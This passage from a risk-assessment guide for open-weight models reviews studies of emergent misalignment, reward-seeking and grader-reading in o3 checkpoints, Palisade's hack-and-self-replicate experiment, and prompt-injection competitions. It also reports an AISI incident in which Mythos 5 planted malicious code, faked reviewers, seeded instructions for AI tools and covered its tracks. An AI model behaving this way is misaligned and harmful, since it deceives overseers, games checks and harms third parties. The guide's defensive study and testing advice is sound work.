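In other tests, safeguards failed without anyone removing them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran the official release of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks and that the model refused none of them.

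Irregular's result seems to conflict with the 90% refusal rate Anthropic measured for the same model, probably because a long technical task in a simulated network looks less harmful than a blunt request to attack something. Refusal rates therefore depend heavily on how testers word their prompts, so a high rate in a model card is weak evidence of low risk.

### Refusals that hide ability

A refusal usually counts as a failure on a benchmark, so safety tuning can make a model look less capable than it is. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 offensive hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, but Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem in their Kimi K3 assessment by testing the US closed models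 with their system-level safeguards switched off.

Knowledge tests have the same problem. Li warns that refusals can lower a heavily safety-tuned model's score by tens of percentage points, so he treats the size estimates for such models as lower bounds. Scores rise by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, so losing 20 points to refusals would make a model look about 18 times smaller than it is.

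Anyone testing a downloaded model should count refusals separately from failed attempts, because only failed attempts suggest that the model can't do the task. A model that refuses a task 20 times may still do it if the prompt is reworded, or a modified copy may do it.

### When narrow fine-tuning spreads

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a coding assistant inserting security holes without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed hostility to people or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

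The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the insecure code. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same code for a security class. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, and its other answers were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in much smaller models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. About 8% of answers were misaligned in a 0.5B model and 9% in a 1B model, and the rate reached 40% in larger ones. But the rate was only about 6% in a 32B model fine-tuned on the insecure code, so the data can matter more than the size. The smallest possible LoRA adapter, made of a single column and a single row, was enough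 to produce the effect in a 14B model.

An expanded version of the first study, which *Nature* published in January 2026, reports rates of up to 50% in the most affected models. All of these experiments used deliberately bad data and questions chosen to bring out the problem. They show that a small fine-tune can have this effect at any size from 0.5B up, but not how common the effect is among the fine-tunes on a download site.

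### More training at the same size

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its developers wanted. These aims are hard to tell apart because a model behaves the same way under either one as long as the grader rewards what the developers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

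They made two copies of each saved version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. These are the shares of attempts in which they broke it:

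| Saved version | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The model's size stayed the same, so parameter count could not have predicted the change. Across 14 other coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers on average, though the trend varied by test. The results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against an invented EU law. This suggests training had made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

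Højmark and colleagues also tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, so the kind of training mattered as well as the amount.

Some of the o3 versions found and read the script that would grade them, in up to a third of attempts on some tests. The versions were unfinished and the tests covered only coding tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to released models. But a home user can run into the same problem if an agent told to make a program's tests pass rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program.

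GLM-5.3, an official release, has shown similar behavior. Z.ai had tried to stop it from exploiting loopholes during training. Irregular then gave it a test that explicitly prohibited reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answers. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it broader access.

### Rules for four kinds of download

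**A base model** should stay in Tier 1, where it has no tools, because there is little to gain from giving it any. It has had no safety tuning, so a user should not offer it to other people without adding a filter. Users can't judge what information it contains by how clumsily it converses. If anyone adds instruction tuning, even as a small adapter, the result needs testing as a new model.

**An official instruction-tuned release** should still begin in the provisional tier, even though it is the version the developer's own test results apply to. Its refusals do not justify relaxing any limits. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) relays Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous, and the company's advice to set explicit limits on its behavior. To check whether a model respects such limits, a user can put it in a Tier 2 container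 with dummy files, forbid it to touch one of them, and give it a task that would be easier with that file. The container's logs will show whether it obeyed. A single violation is a good reason to keep the model away from real data. Passing is weaker evidence, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize a test and adjust their behavior.

**A community fine-tune** needs its own evaluation, because the original model's results may no longer hold. The user should find out what data went into it and ask it open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, repeating each one several times. If 8% of a model's answers are misaligned, there is a 57% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer in ten, and a 92% chance in thirty. Those odds assume that the questions are as revealing as the researchers' own, and they don't apply to behavior that appears only when triggered. A fine-tune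 with undisclosed data should therefore have no access to passwords or personal files, even if it answers every question well.

**A version with its refusals removed** is probably about as capable as the original, and the user should set its tier on that assumption. Removing refusals does not in itself make a model hostile. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The second model accepted far more harmful requests but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. For someone testing alone, the main added danger is prompt injection, because the model is less likely to refuse a harmful instruction hidden in a web page. The model should not read untrusted text while it has access to anything valuable. Sharing the model with colleagues adds the risk of misuse, which a stricter sandbox won't prevent.

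## Measuring coding and hacking ability

The deliberate damage a model could do with a shell depends on how well it writes code, administers a computer and finds security flaws. Parameter count is a guide to these skills at the very bottom of the scale, where models can't write working programs. Above that, users who go by size assume that a much larger model is also much better at this work. An experiment published in May 2026 compared models of several sizes on a task that requires all three skills.

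### The Palisade experiment

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether AI agents could break into a server and set up a working copy of a language model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

In most runs, an isolated network connected two containers, one holding the agent and the other a deliberately vulnerable web application. Each application had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The prompt named the target and told the agent to break in and copy the model's parameters, inference engine and harness onto it. The agent then worked alone. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a test request. Open-weight models copied themselves, while closed models, which have no access to their own parameters, copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

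These are the results on the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 9 of 25 (36%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 25 of 31 (81%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 27B | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
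| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unpublished | Unpublished | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The 27B model succeeded more often than the older 122B model. The 122B model's success rate fell to 6% when the agent also had to launch the next attack from the copy. In a separate demonstration, the 27B model copied itself from one machine to three others in turn, in four countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A 100B cutoff would have classed the 27B model as safe and the 122B model as dangerous.

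The gap between the two models is uncertain. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at roughly 22% to 47% for the 27B model and 10% to 33% for the 122B model. The two models also ran in different harnesses. The 122B model had more to copy, about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues attribute most late failures to slow transfers or an overfull prompt.

The 122B model was at least as good as the 27B model at breaking in, but it was worse at the next step, which was to start a second agent to do the copying. It managed this in only 15 of the 30 runs in which it had taken control, compared with 27 of 28 for the 27B model. Some of that difference may come from the harness.

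The 122B model uses only 10 billion parameters per token, so the 27B model is the larger of the two by active parameters. Across all four Qwen models, working copies increase with active parameters, but the highest break-in rate belongs to a model with only 3 billion.

The two 35B models provide the strongest evidence against judging a model by its size. They have the same total and active parameter counts, and they ran in the same harness on the same hardware. The newer one took control of the server in 81% of runs and the older one in 36%, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

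Claude's results also improved quickly from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only 6% of them. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced one in 81%. Most of that gain came from improvements in moving large files and getting an inference engine to run, which are ordinary system administration tasks. A model with tools can therefore become more dangerous just by getting better at everyday computer work.

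### Why outside experts were not alarmed

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes two experts who had no part in the study. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the self-replication as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks than about models spreading on their own. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the agent "a worm with a planner attached", though he thought the rate of improvement was new.

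Sending a hundred gigabytes or more across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. The target server also needs a graphics processor large enough to run the copied model, and few servers on the internet have one. Air and colleagues, who gave their agents the target's address, think that finding such servers would be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Someone testing a model at home has more reason to look at the break-in rates. A home network may contain an old storage drive or a router with a known flaw, and usually nobody monitors the traffic. Such devices resemble the experiment's easy targets more than a well-run company's servers do. The result is a good reason to keep them out of an agent's reach, though it doesn't suggest that a model would attack them unprompted.

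### ExploitBench and the largest models

The Palisade targets were easy. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is much harder. It has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. A grading program runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points depending on how much control the exploit gains. Testers usually report the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

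At this level, size seems to help. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, scored 24% with about 753 billion. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. But it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

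A month later, GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 with about a quarter as many parameters. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3. The two GLM models share a base, so the 30-point gain came entirely from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that part of that training was practice at finding security flaws in controlled environments. Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large as GLM-5.2 but scored only 8 points higher, and some of that difference may be due to its different developer and training.

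Irregular's tests ranked the models in the same order. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of long attack tasks, and that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable but had no confirmed solutions in a harder set. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, which Pogorelec describes as Irregular's best result for an open-weight model at the time.

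Size still appears to matter for the hardest work. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far too large for a gaming card, and nothing in the Palisade results suggests that a 27B model could match them on ExploitBench. A very large model is therefore more likely to be good at hacking than a small one. But ranking the models by parameter count alone would have put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.3 and would not have separated GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2.

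General coding scores can also miss hacking ability. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Z.ai measured 66.9% for GLM-5.3 and 67.5% for Kimi K3. The same two models are 22 points apart on ExploitBench, so a user needs to look at both kinds of test. More capable models are also likely to break out of badly configured containers more often than weaker ones, so a high score is a reason to run tool calls in a virtual machine.

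### Looking for published results

A thorough hacking test can take days, so a user should first check whether somebody has already tested the model. Government evaluators publish results for some leading open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out about three weeks after the model's release and rated its hacking ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's. Developers sometimes publish test results too. The *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), which describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, has a section on offensive hacking and another on an independent evaluation by Irregular.

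The results have to be for the exact version, because a report on GLM-5.2 would greatly understate what GLM-5.3 can do. Quantization usually makes a model slightly worse, so results for the full-precision original give a cautious estimate of a quantized copy's ability. They are a poor guide to a fine-tune, because the extra training may have added new skills.

Results also depend on the type of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. A model that solves individual puzzles well may still fail at tasks that require dozens of steps.

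### Running a small test

A small model or a community fine-tune may have no published results, but its user can test it on a short set of coding tasks and capture-the-flag puzzles. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the solver exploits a planted weakness to find a hidden string, the flag. These puzzles suit home testing because a program can check the answer, and the practice target can run in a container beside the agent's, as in the Palisade experiment.

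AISI ran a professional version with 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones that a technical person with little security experience could solve to ones that need a decade of practice. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. On the simulated company network, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

Someone at home can scale this down to a dozen easy puzzles and a dozen short programming tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI's Inspect framework can run the set and keep the logs. The provisional tier's limits still apply during testing, so the agent has no passwords or real data and can reach only the practice target. Because the tests use tools, they need at least a Tier 2 container.

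The token limit should be high. GLM-5.3 used an average of 11.3 million tokens on an ExploitBench task before it first reached the lowest scoring level. A limit of one million would probably have stopped many attempts that might have succeeded, and a tester would have recorded them as failures. Easy puzzles need far fewer tokens, but a tester should still check how many failed attempts ended at the limit.

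Refusals need to be counted separately, as explained above. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals.

Public puzzles can overstate ability, because a model may have seen the solutions in training. Pogorelec describes a test in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. Code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, but changing a puzzle's details or writing a new one helps. When choosing a tier, overstating ability is a less serious mistake than understating it, because it leads only to stricter isolation than necessary.

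The test can often be short. If the model solves several puzzles in its first few attempts, the user has little reason to continue, because the model has shown it can do this kind of work. A long test is necessary only when the model keeps failing.

### How a weak harness hides ability

A test measures a model together with its harness, and a fault in the harness can look like a lack of skill. Japan's AI Safety Institute had this problem when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 3.8% in the first run, compared with 17.5% for its predecessor.

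The institute read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it wrote there earned no points. The logs contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its turns. Without its earlier reasoning, a model has to work out its plan again at every step. The institute then changed three settings that control whether the harness requests reasoning, keeps it, and sends it back to the model with the next turn. In the second run, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task.

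Its score rose to 52.1%, while GLM-5.2 gained only a few points. Other testers' results for the same two models show how much depends on the set-up:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first run | 17.5% | 3.8% | One |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | One |
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Three, combined |
| CAISI | Not in this comparison | About 61% | Best of three |

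The institute changed all three settings together, so it could not tell which one made the difference. It warns that people who download open-weight models can freely change the tools, prompts and method, so failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. AISI, a well-resourced evaluator, says its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune the set-up for them.

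A better harness can also make a small model more capable. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 32B model in a simple harness copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target. They did not try to tailor their own harnesses to the models, but they think doing so could raise the success rates.

Some simple precautions catch most of these faults:

- Copy the settings that the developer recommends. GLM-5.3's model card, for example, advises anyone reproducing its benchmark scores to leave its reasoning effort at the maximum.
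- Begin with a trivial task, such as reading a file and submitting its contents. If the model fails, the harness probably needs fixing.
- Read the logs of several failures. An attempt in which the model never used a tool or never submitted an answer is evidence about the harness, and it should not count as a failure of the model.
- Use a harness at least as good as the one the model will have later. Results from a bare script don't carry over to a polished coding agent.

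A score far below that of an older or smaller related model is another warning sign. An implausible result of this kind led the Japanese institute to check its logs.

### What a run of failures can show

Suppose the harness works and the model fails every attempt. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a run of failures 5% of the time:

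(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A model that succeeds once in seven tries has about a 5% chance of failing all 20. About 60 attempts bring p down to 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
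| 300 | 1% |

The older 35B model in the Palisade experiment produced no working copies in 25 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 11%. Its successor produced working copies in 13% of attempts. These results don't prove that the newer model was better at the whole task, but the break-in rates show that it was better at the first part, breaking in.

A low success rate still matters if an agent can keep trying. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A measured rate based on only a few successes is also very uncertain. If a model succeeds in three of 20 attempts, its measured rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

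The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the engine always picks the most probable token, repeated attempts may be nearly identical, and 20 of them provide little more information than one. Some randomness in the engine's choices avoids this. If a model fails all five attempts at each of a dozen puzzles, the formula uses those 60 failures to limit its average success rate on those puzzles to about 5%. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of tasks, and running more attempts doesn't make up for a broken harness.

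### Ability and inclination

Measured coding and hacking ability is the best single sign of what a model could do with tools. It differed between the two 35B models and between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, while parameter count showed no difference within either pair. It also reflects training data, instruction tuning and everything else that went into the model, including what the developer never disclosed. The main exception is behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

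Puzzle scores and other measures of ability don't show whether a model will attack something without being told to. Air and colleagues explicitly instructed their agents to break in, and the task in ExploitBench is to produce exploits. Ability can also grow without a matching change in inclination. Air and colleagues cite AISI figures in which models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But they also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and came under pressure to keep a service running. Inclination therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation.

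A high score justifies stricter isolation because of the harm the model could do, even if it has behaved well so far. A low score from a sound test is some evidence that a model could not defeat a properly configured sandbox, but not that it will be careful. A model that fails every puzzle can still delete a folder by mistake if it has access to it.

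## Counting tools, network access and untrusted input

A model can use its abilities only as far as its permissions allow, so the same 7B model can need a different tier for each job. If it only summarises articles pasted into a chat window, it can run in Tier 1, because the worst it can do is write a misleading summary. As a coding agent with a shell, it needs at least a Tier 2 container. As an email assistant, it needs its owner's login and a connection to the mail server, which only Tier 3 allows.

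Where a model is installed can also affect its risk. Fleshman and Lucas (2026) found in *Living off the Local Model* that the small language model built into a web browser can be useful to an intruder who already has access to the machine, because it is already installed.

### An inventory to fill in

The inventory below expands LLNL's list of planned connections into six permissions, which are more detailed than AISI's tooling and network axes. The last three columns show how a user might fill it in for the three jobs above.

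| Permission | What to write down | Article summariser | Coding agent | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Which commands it can run, and where | None | Any, inside a container | None |
| Files | Which folders it can read or change | None | A copy of one project | Attachments |
| Credentials | Every password, key and logged-in session within reach | None | None | Email login |
| Network | Every outside system it can contact | None | None | Mail server |
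| Other people's text | Web pages, emails, documents and code by others | Pasted articles | Libraries in the project | All incoming email |
| Actions that cannot be undone | Sending, paying, publishing, deleting | None | None, since the original is elsewhere | Sending and deleting email |

The entries should describe what the agent could reach, which is often more than its job requires. A shell can read every file its user account can read, including saved passwords. A tool that fetches web pages can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain text from a private file.

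Configuration files count too, because they can reveal where an agent is running. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an agent in a sandbox whose only outside network access was a link to its language model, and asked it to find out where it was. From names left in the settings, it identified AISI and worked out the full name of an employee. The researchers removed clues after each round, but the agent kept finding others.

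### Which permissions are dangerous together

The best-known dangerous combination is untrusted text, private data and a network connection. For example, an attacker can put instructions on a web page telling an agent to look for passwords. If the agent follows them and finds a password in a file, it can send the password to the attacker over the network. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft, because the agent then has no malicious instructions to follow, no private data to leak or no way to send it.

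A single email login exposes an assistant to messages from strangers, gives it access to private messages, and lets it send new ones. The email assistant is therefore riskier than the coding agent with its unrestricted shell, even though the email assistant's inventory looks short.

Untrusted text is also dangerous when the model can use a shell or take an action that can't be undone, even if no data leaves the machine. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks its owner's inbox for urgent messages. Text planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the owner misses the deadline even though the attacker steals nothing.

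A shell with open internet access can be dangerous without any attacker, as AISI found in the incident described below.

### Whether larger models resist prompt injection better

Parameter count would help somewhat in deciding which models may read other people's text if large models were much better at ignoring planted instructions. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, Brooker (2026) tested whether they are, using open-weight models. NOTAMs are notices that warn pilots about problems such as closed runways, and each has coded fields and a passage of free text. Brooker planted false statements in the free text, such as an invented exemption from a rule, and had the models assess the safety of an airport. An AI judge then decided whether the planted text had compromised the answer.

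| Model | Parameters | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Answers judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 63.9% | 55.8% to 71.3% | 144 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17B active | 61.2% | 52.9% to 68.8% | 139 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | 57.1% | 48.9% to 65.0% | 140 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 52.9% | 44.6% to 61.0% | 138 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 59.2% | 50.9% to 66.9% | 142 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 63.2% | 55.1% to 70.6% | 144 |
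| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 56.7% | 48.7% to 64.3% | 150 |

All the intervals overlap, and neither of the two largest models has the highest or the lowest rate. Brooker lists Scout by its active parameters, but using its total of 109 billion doesn't produce a trend either.

Brooker concludes only that parameter count did not predict susceptibility among these models, and points out several weaknesses in the comparison. It had no matching set of clean prompts, so some of the apparent successes may be ordinary mistakes. In the study's main runs, the judge marked 4% of Qwen3-32B's answers to clean prompts as compromised, and 13% of gpt-oss-20b's. The two gpt-oss models could write up to 8,192 tokens and the others only 2,048. Two of the attack types did not differ from the basic one, so the test was less varied than it looks. The attack texts in this part of the study came from an automated search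 against Llama 3.1 8B, which may have made that model look more susceptible. The intervals were about 16 points wide, so the test could have missed a modest effect of model size but would probably have detected a large one.

Two public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan support the same conclusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in March and April 2025 to make 22 leading models break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues found little correlation between a model's robustness and its size or capability. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Most of the models were closed and their sizes unpublished, so this is weaker evidence about parameter count than Brooker's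 table.

The route of the attack made a bigger difference. Instructions hidden in data that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly into the chat. Participants chose their own methods, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is a good reason to give text written by other people its own row in the inventory.

Dziemian and colleagues ran the successor, which used only hidden instructions. In 272,000 attempts against 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than Brooker's, partly because in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from its user. The correlation between success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but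 attacks worked on Gemini 8.5% of the time and on Kimi 4.8%. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition with new scenarios, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT*.

### OpenClaw's advice against small models

OpenClaw is a popular open-source program that turns a language model into a personal agent with access to files, messages and a shell. Its documentation page *Prompt injection* reverses the usual size rule, telling users not to give tools or untrusted inboxes to "older/weaker/smaller tiers" of model because they are easier to hijack. The page recommends the best model of the latest generation for any agent that can run tools, but says small models are usually fine for chat with trusted input and no tools. Another version of the page describes the injection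 risk with smaller models as "often too high" for agents with tools.

The developers' main evidence is Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where attack success rates within the Claude family rose as capability fell, from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The developers also quote the 8.5% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits the advice less well because Gemini was one of the more capable models in the competition and the easiest to attack.

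Brooker's second experiment gives the advice some independent support. It used real NOTAMs, along with planted text in the same clipped style. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on planted content in 6% of 80 attacks, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 in 16%. The rates were 12.5% for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and 40% for GPT-6 Luna. The two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 27 billion parameters, passed it on in 33% and 35%. The experiment used only 24 different planted texts, so the smaller gaps between models could easily change if it were repeated.

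The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they compare different sets of models. OpenClaw's developers mostly compare a company's best model with its cheaper ones. The better model tends to be harder to hijack, but this may be because it had more safety training, not because it is larger. Brooker compared open-weight models from several developers, which is the choice a local user faces, and larger models were no harder to hijack. Someone who follows OpenClaw's advice by replacing an 8B Llama with a 70B one has little reason to expect better protection.

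Still, the advice leads to safer decisions than the usual size rule. Someone who thinks a 3B model is harmless may let it read email and run shell commands, yet these studies give no evidence that small models resist hijacking better. A weak model may fail to carry out a complicated planted instruction, as some did in the template experiments, but deleting a folder takes only one command. The evidence supports treating local models of every size as easy to hijack.

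Even a resistant model needs limits, because attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker with the 4.8% success rate seen against Kimi K2 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Against Claude Opus 4.5, where the rate was 0.5%, an attacker would need about 200 tries for the same chance. Both figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user, since the competition let attackers see the conversation they were attacking. OpenClaw's developers also treat the choice of model as only a first layer of defense, and rely on sandboxes and tool restrictions to protect anything a user can't risk losing.

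### AISI's July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour.

The agents had been doing an ordinary hacking exercise, trying to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI was comparing two such networks and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. It had put the agents in virtual machines but given them open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought these two choices made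 the outcome "entirely unsurprising".

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

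In the most serious case, Mythos 5 seems to have mistaken the open-source project for part of the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then created fake identities to persuade the maintainers to accept it, including an account that posed as an independent reviewer. It also emailed the maintainers under invented names and planted instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the project's pages. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

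A human maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public tested the code in a sandbox. Other agents working on the exercise found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

No agent escaped from its virtual machine or tried to. The machine protected the host, but AISI had left the network open. Nobody had hijacked the agents, either. They were trying to finish the task, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led them to conclude that it had no solution within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain their behavior, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where the prompt was correct.

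AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A permission that was reasonable for those models had become dangerous even though the set-up hadn't changed. The same thing happens when a home user installs a new model in an old harness and keeps all the permissions.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, after staff tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how they design the tests. Testers now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

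It is still unclear whether the agent knew its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though less prominently. A line in the prompt forbidding attacks on real people is therefore not enough protection. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

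These were frontier models, among the most capable in the world at the time, so the incident doesn't show that a 7B model on a laptop would invent a fake reviewer. Most models of that size probably couldn't keep up such a campaign. The Record counts the incident as the third disclosure in three weeks of agents affecting real systems during tests. Before it, OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox, and Anthropic's had compromised three organisations through internet access left open by mistake.

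The set-up is more relevant to a home user than the models are. Someone who runs an agent in a container with Docker's default network settings gets the same shell, open connection and lack of live monitoring, and a downloaded model comes with no outside filter.

### Controls for each permission

Each permission in the inventory calls for its own control:

| Permission | Control |
|---|---|
| Shell | Run commands in a container, or in a virtual machine if the agent also has network access or real data |
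| Files | Give it a copy of the folder it needs, read-only unless the task requires changes |
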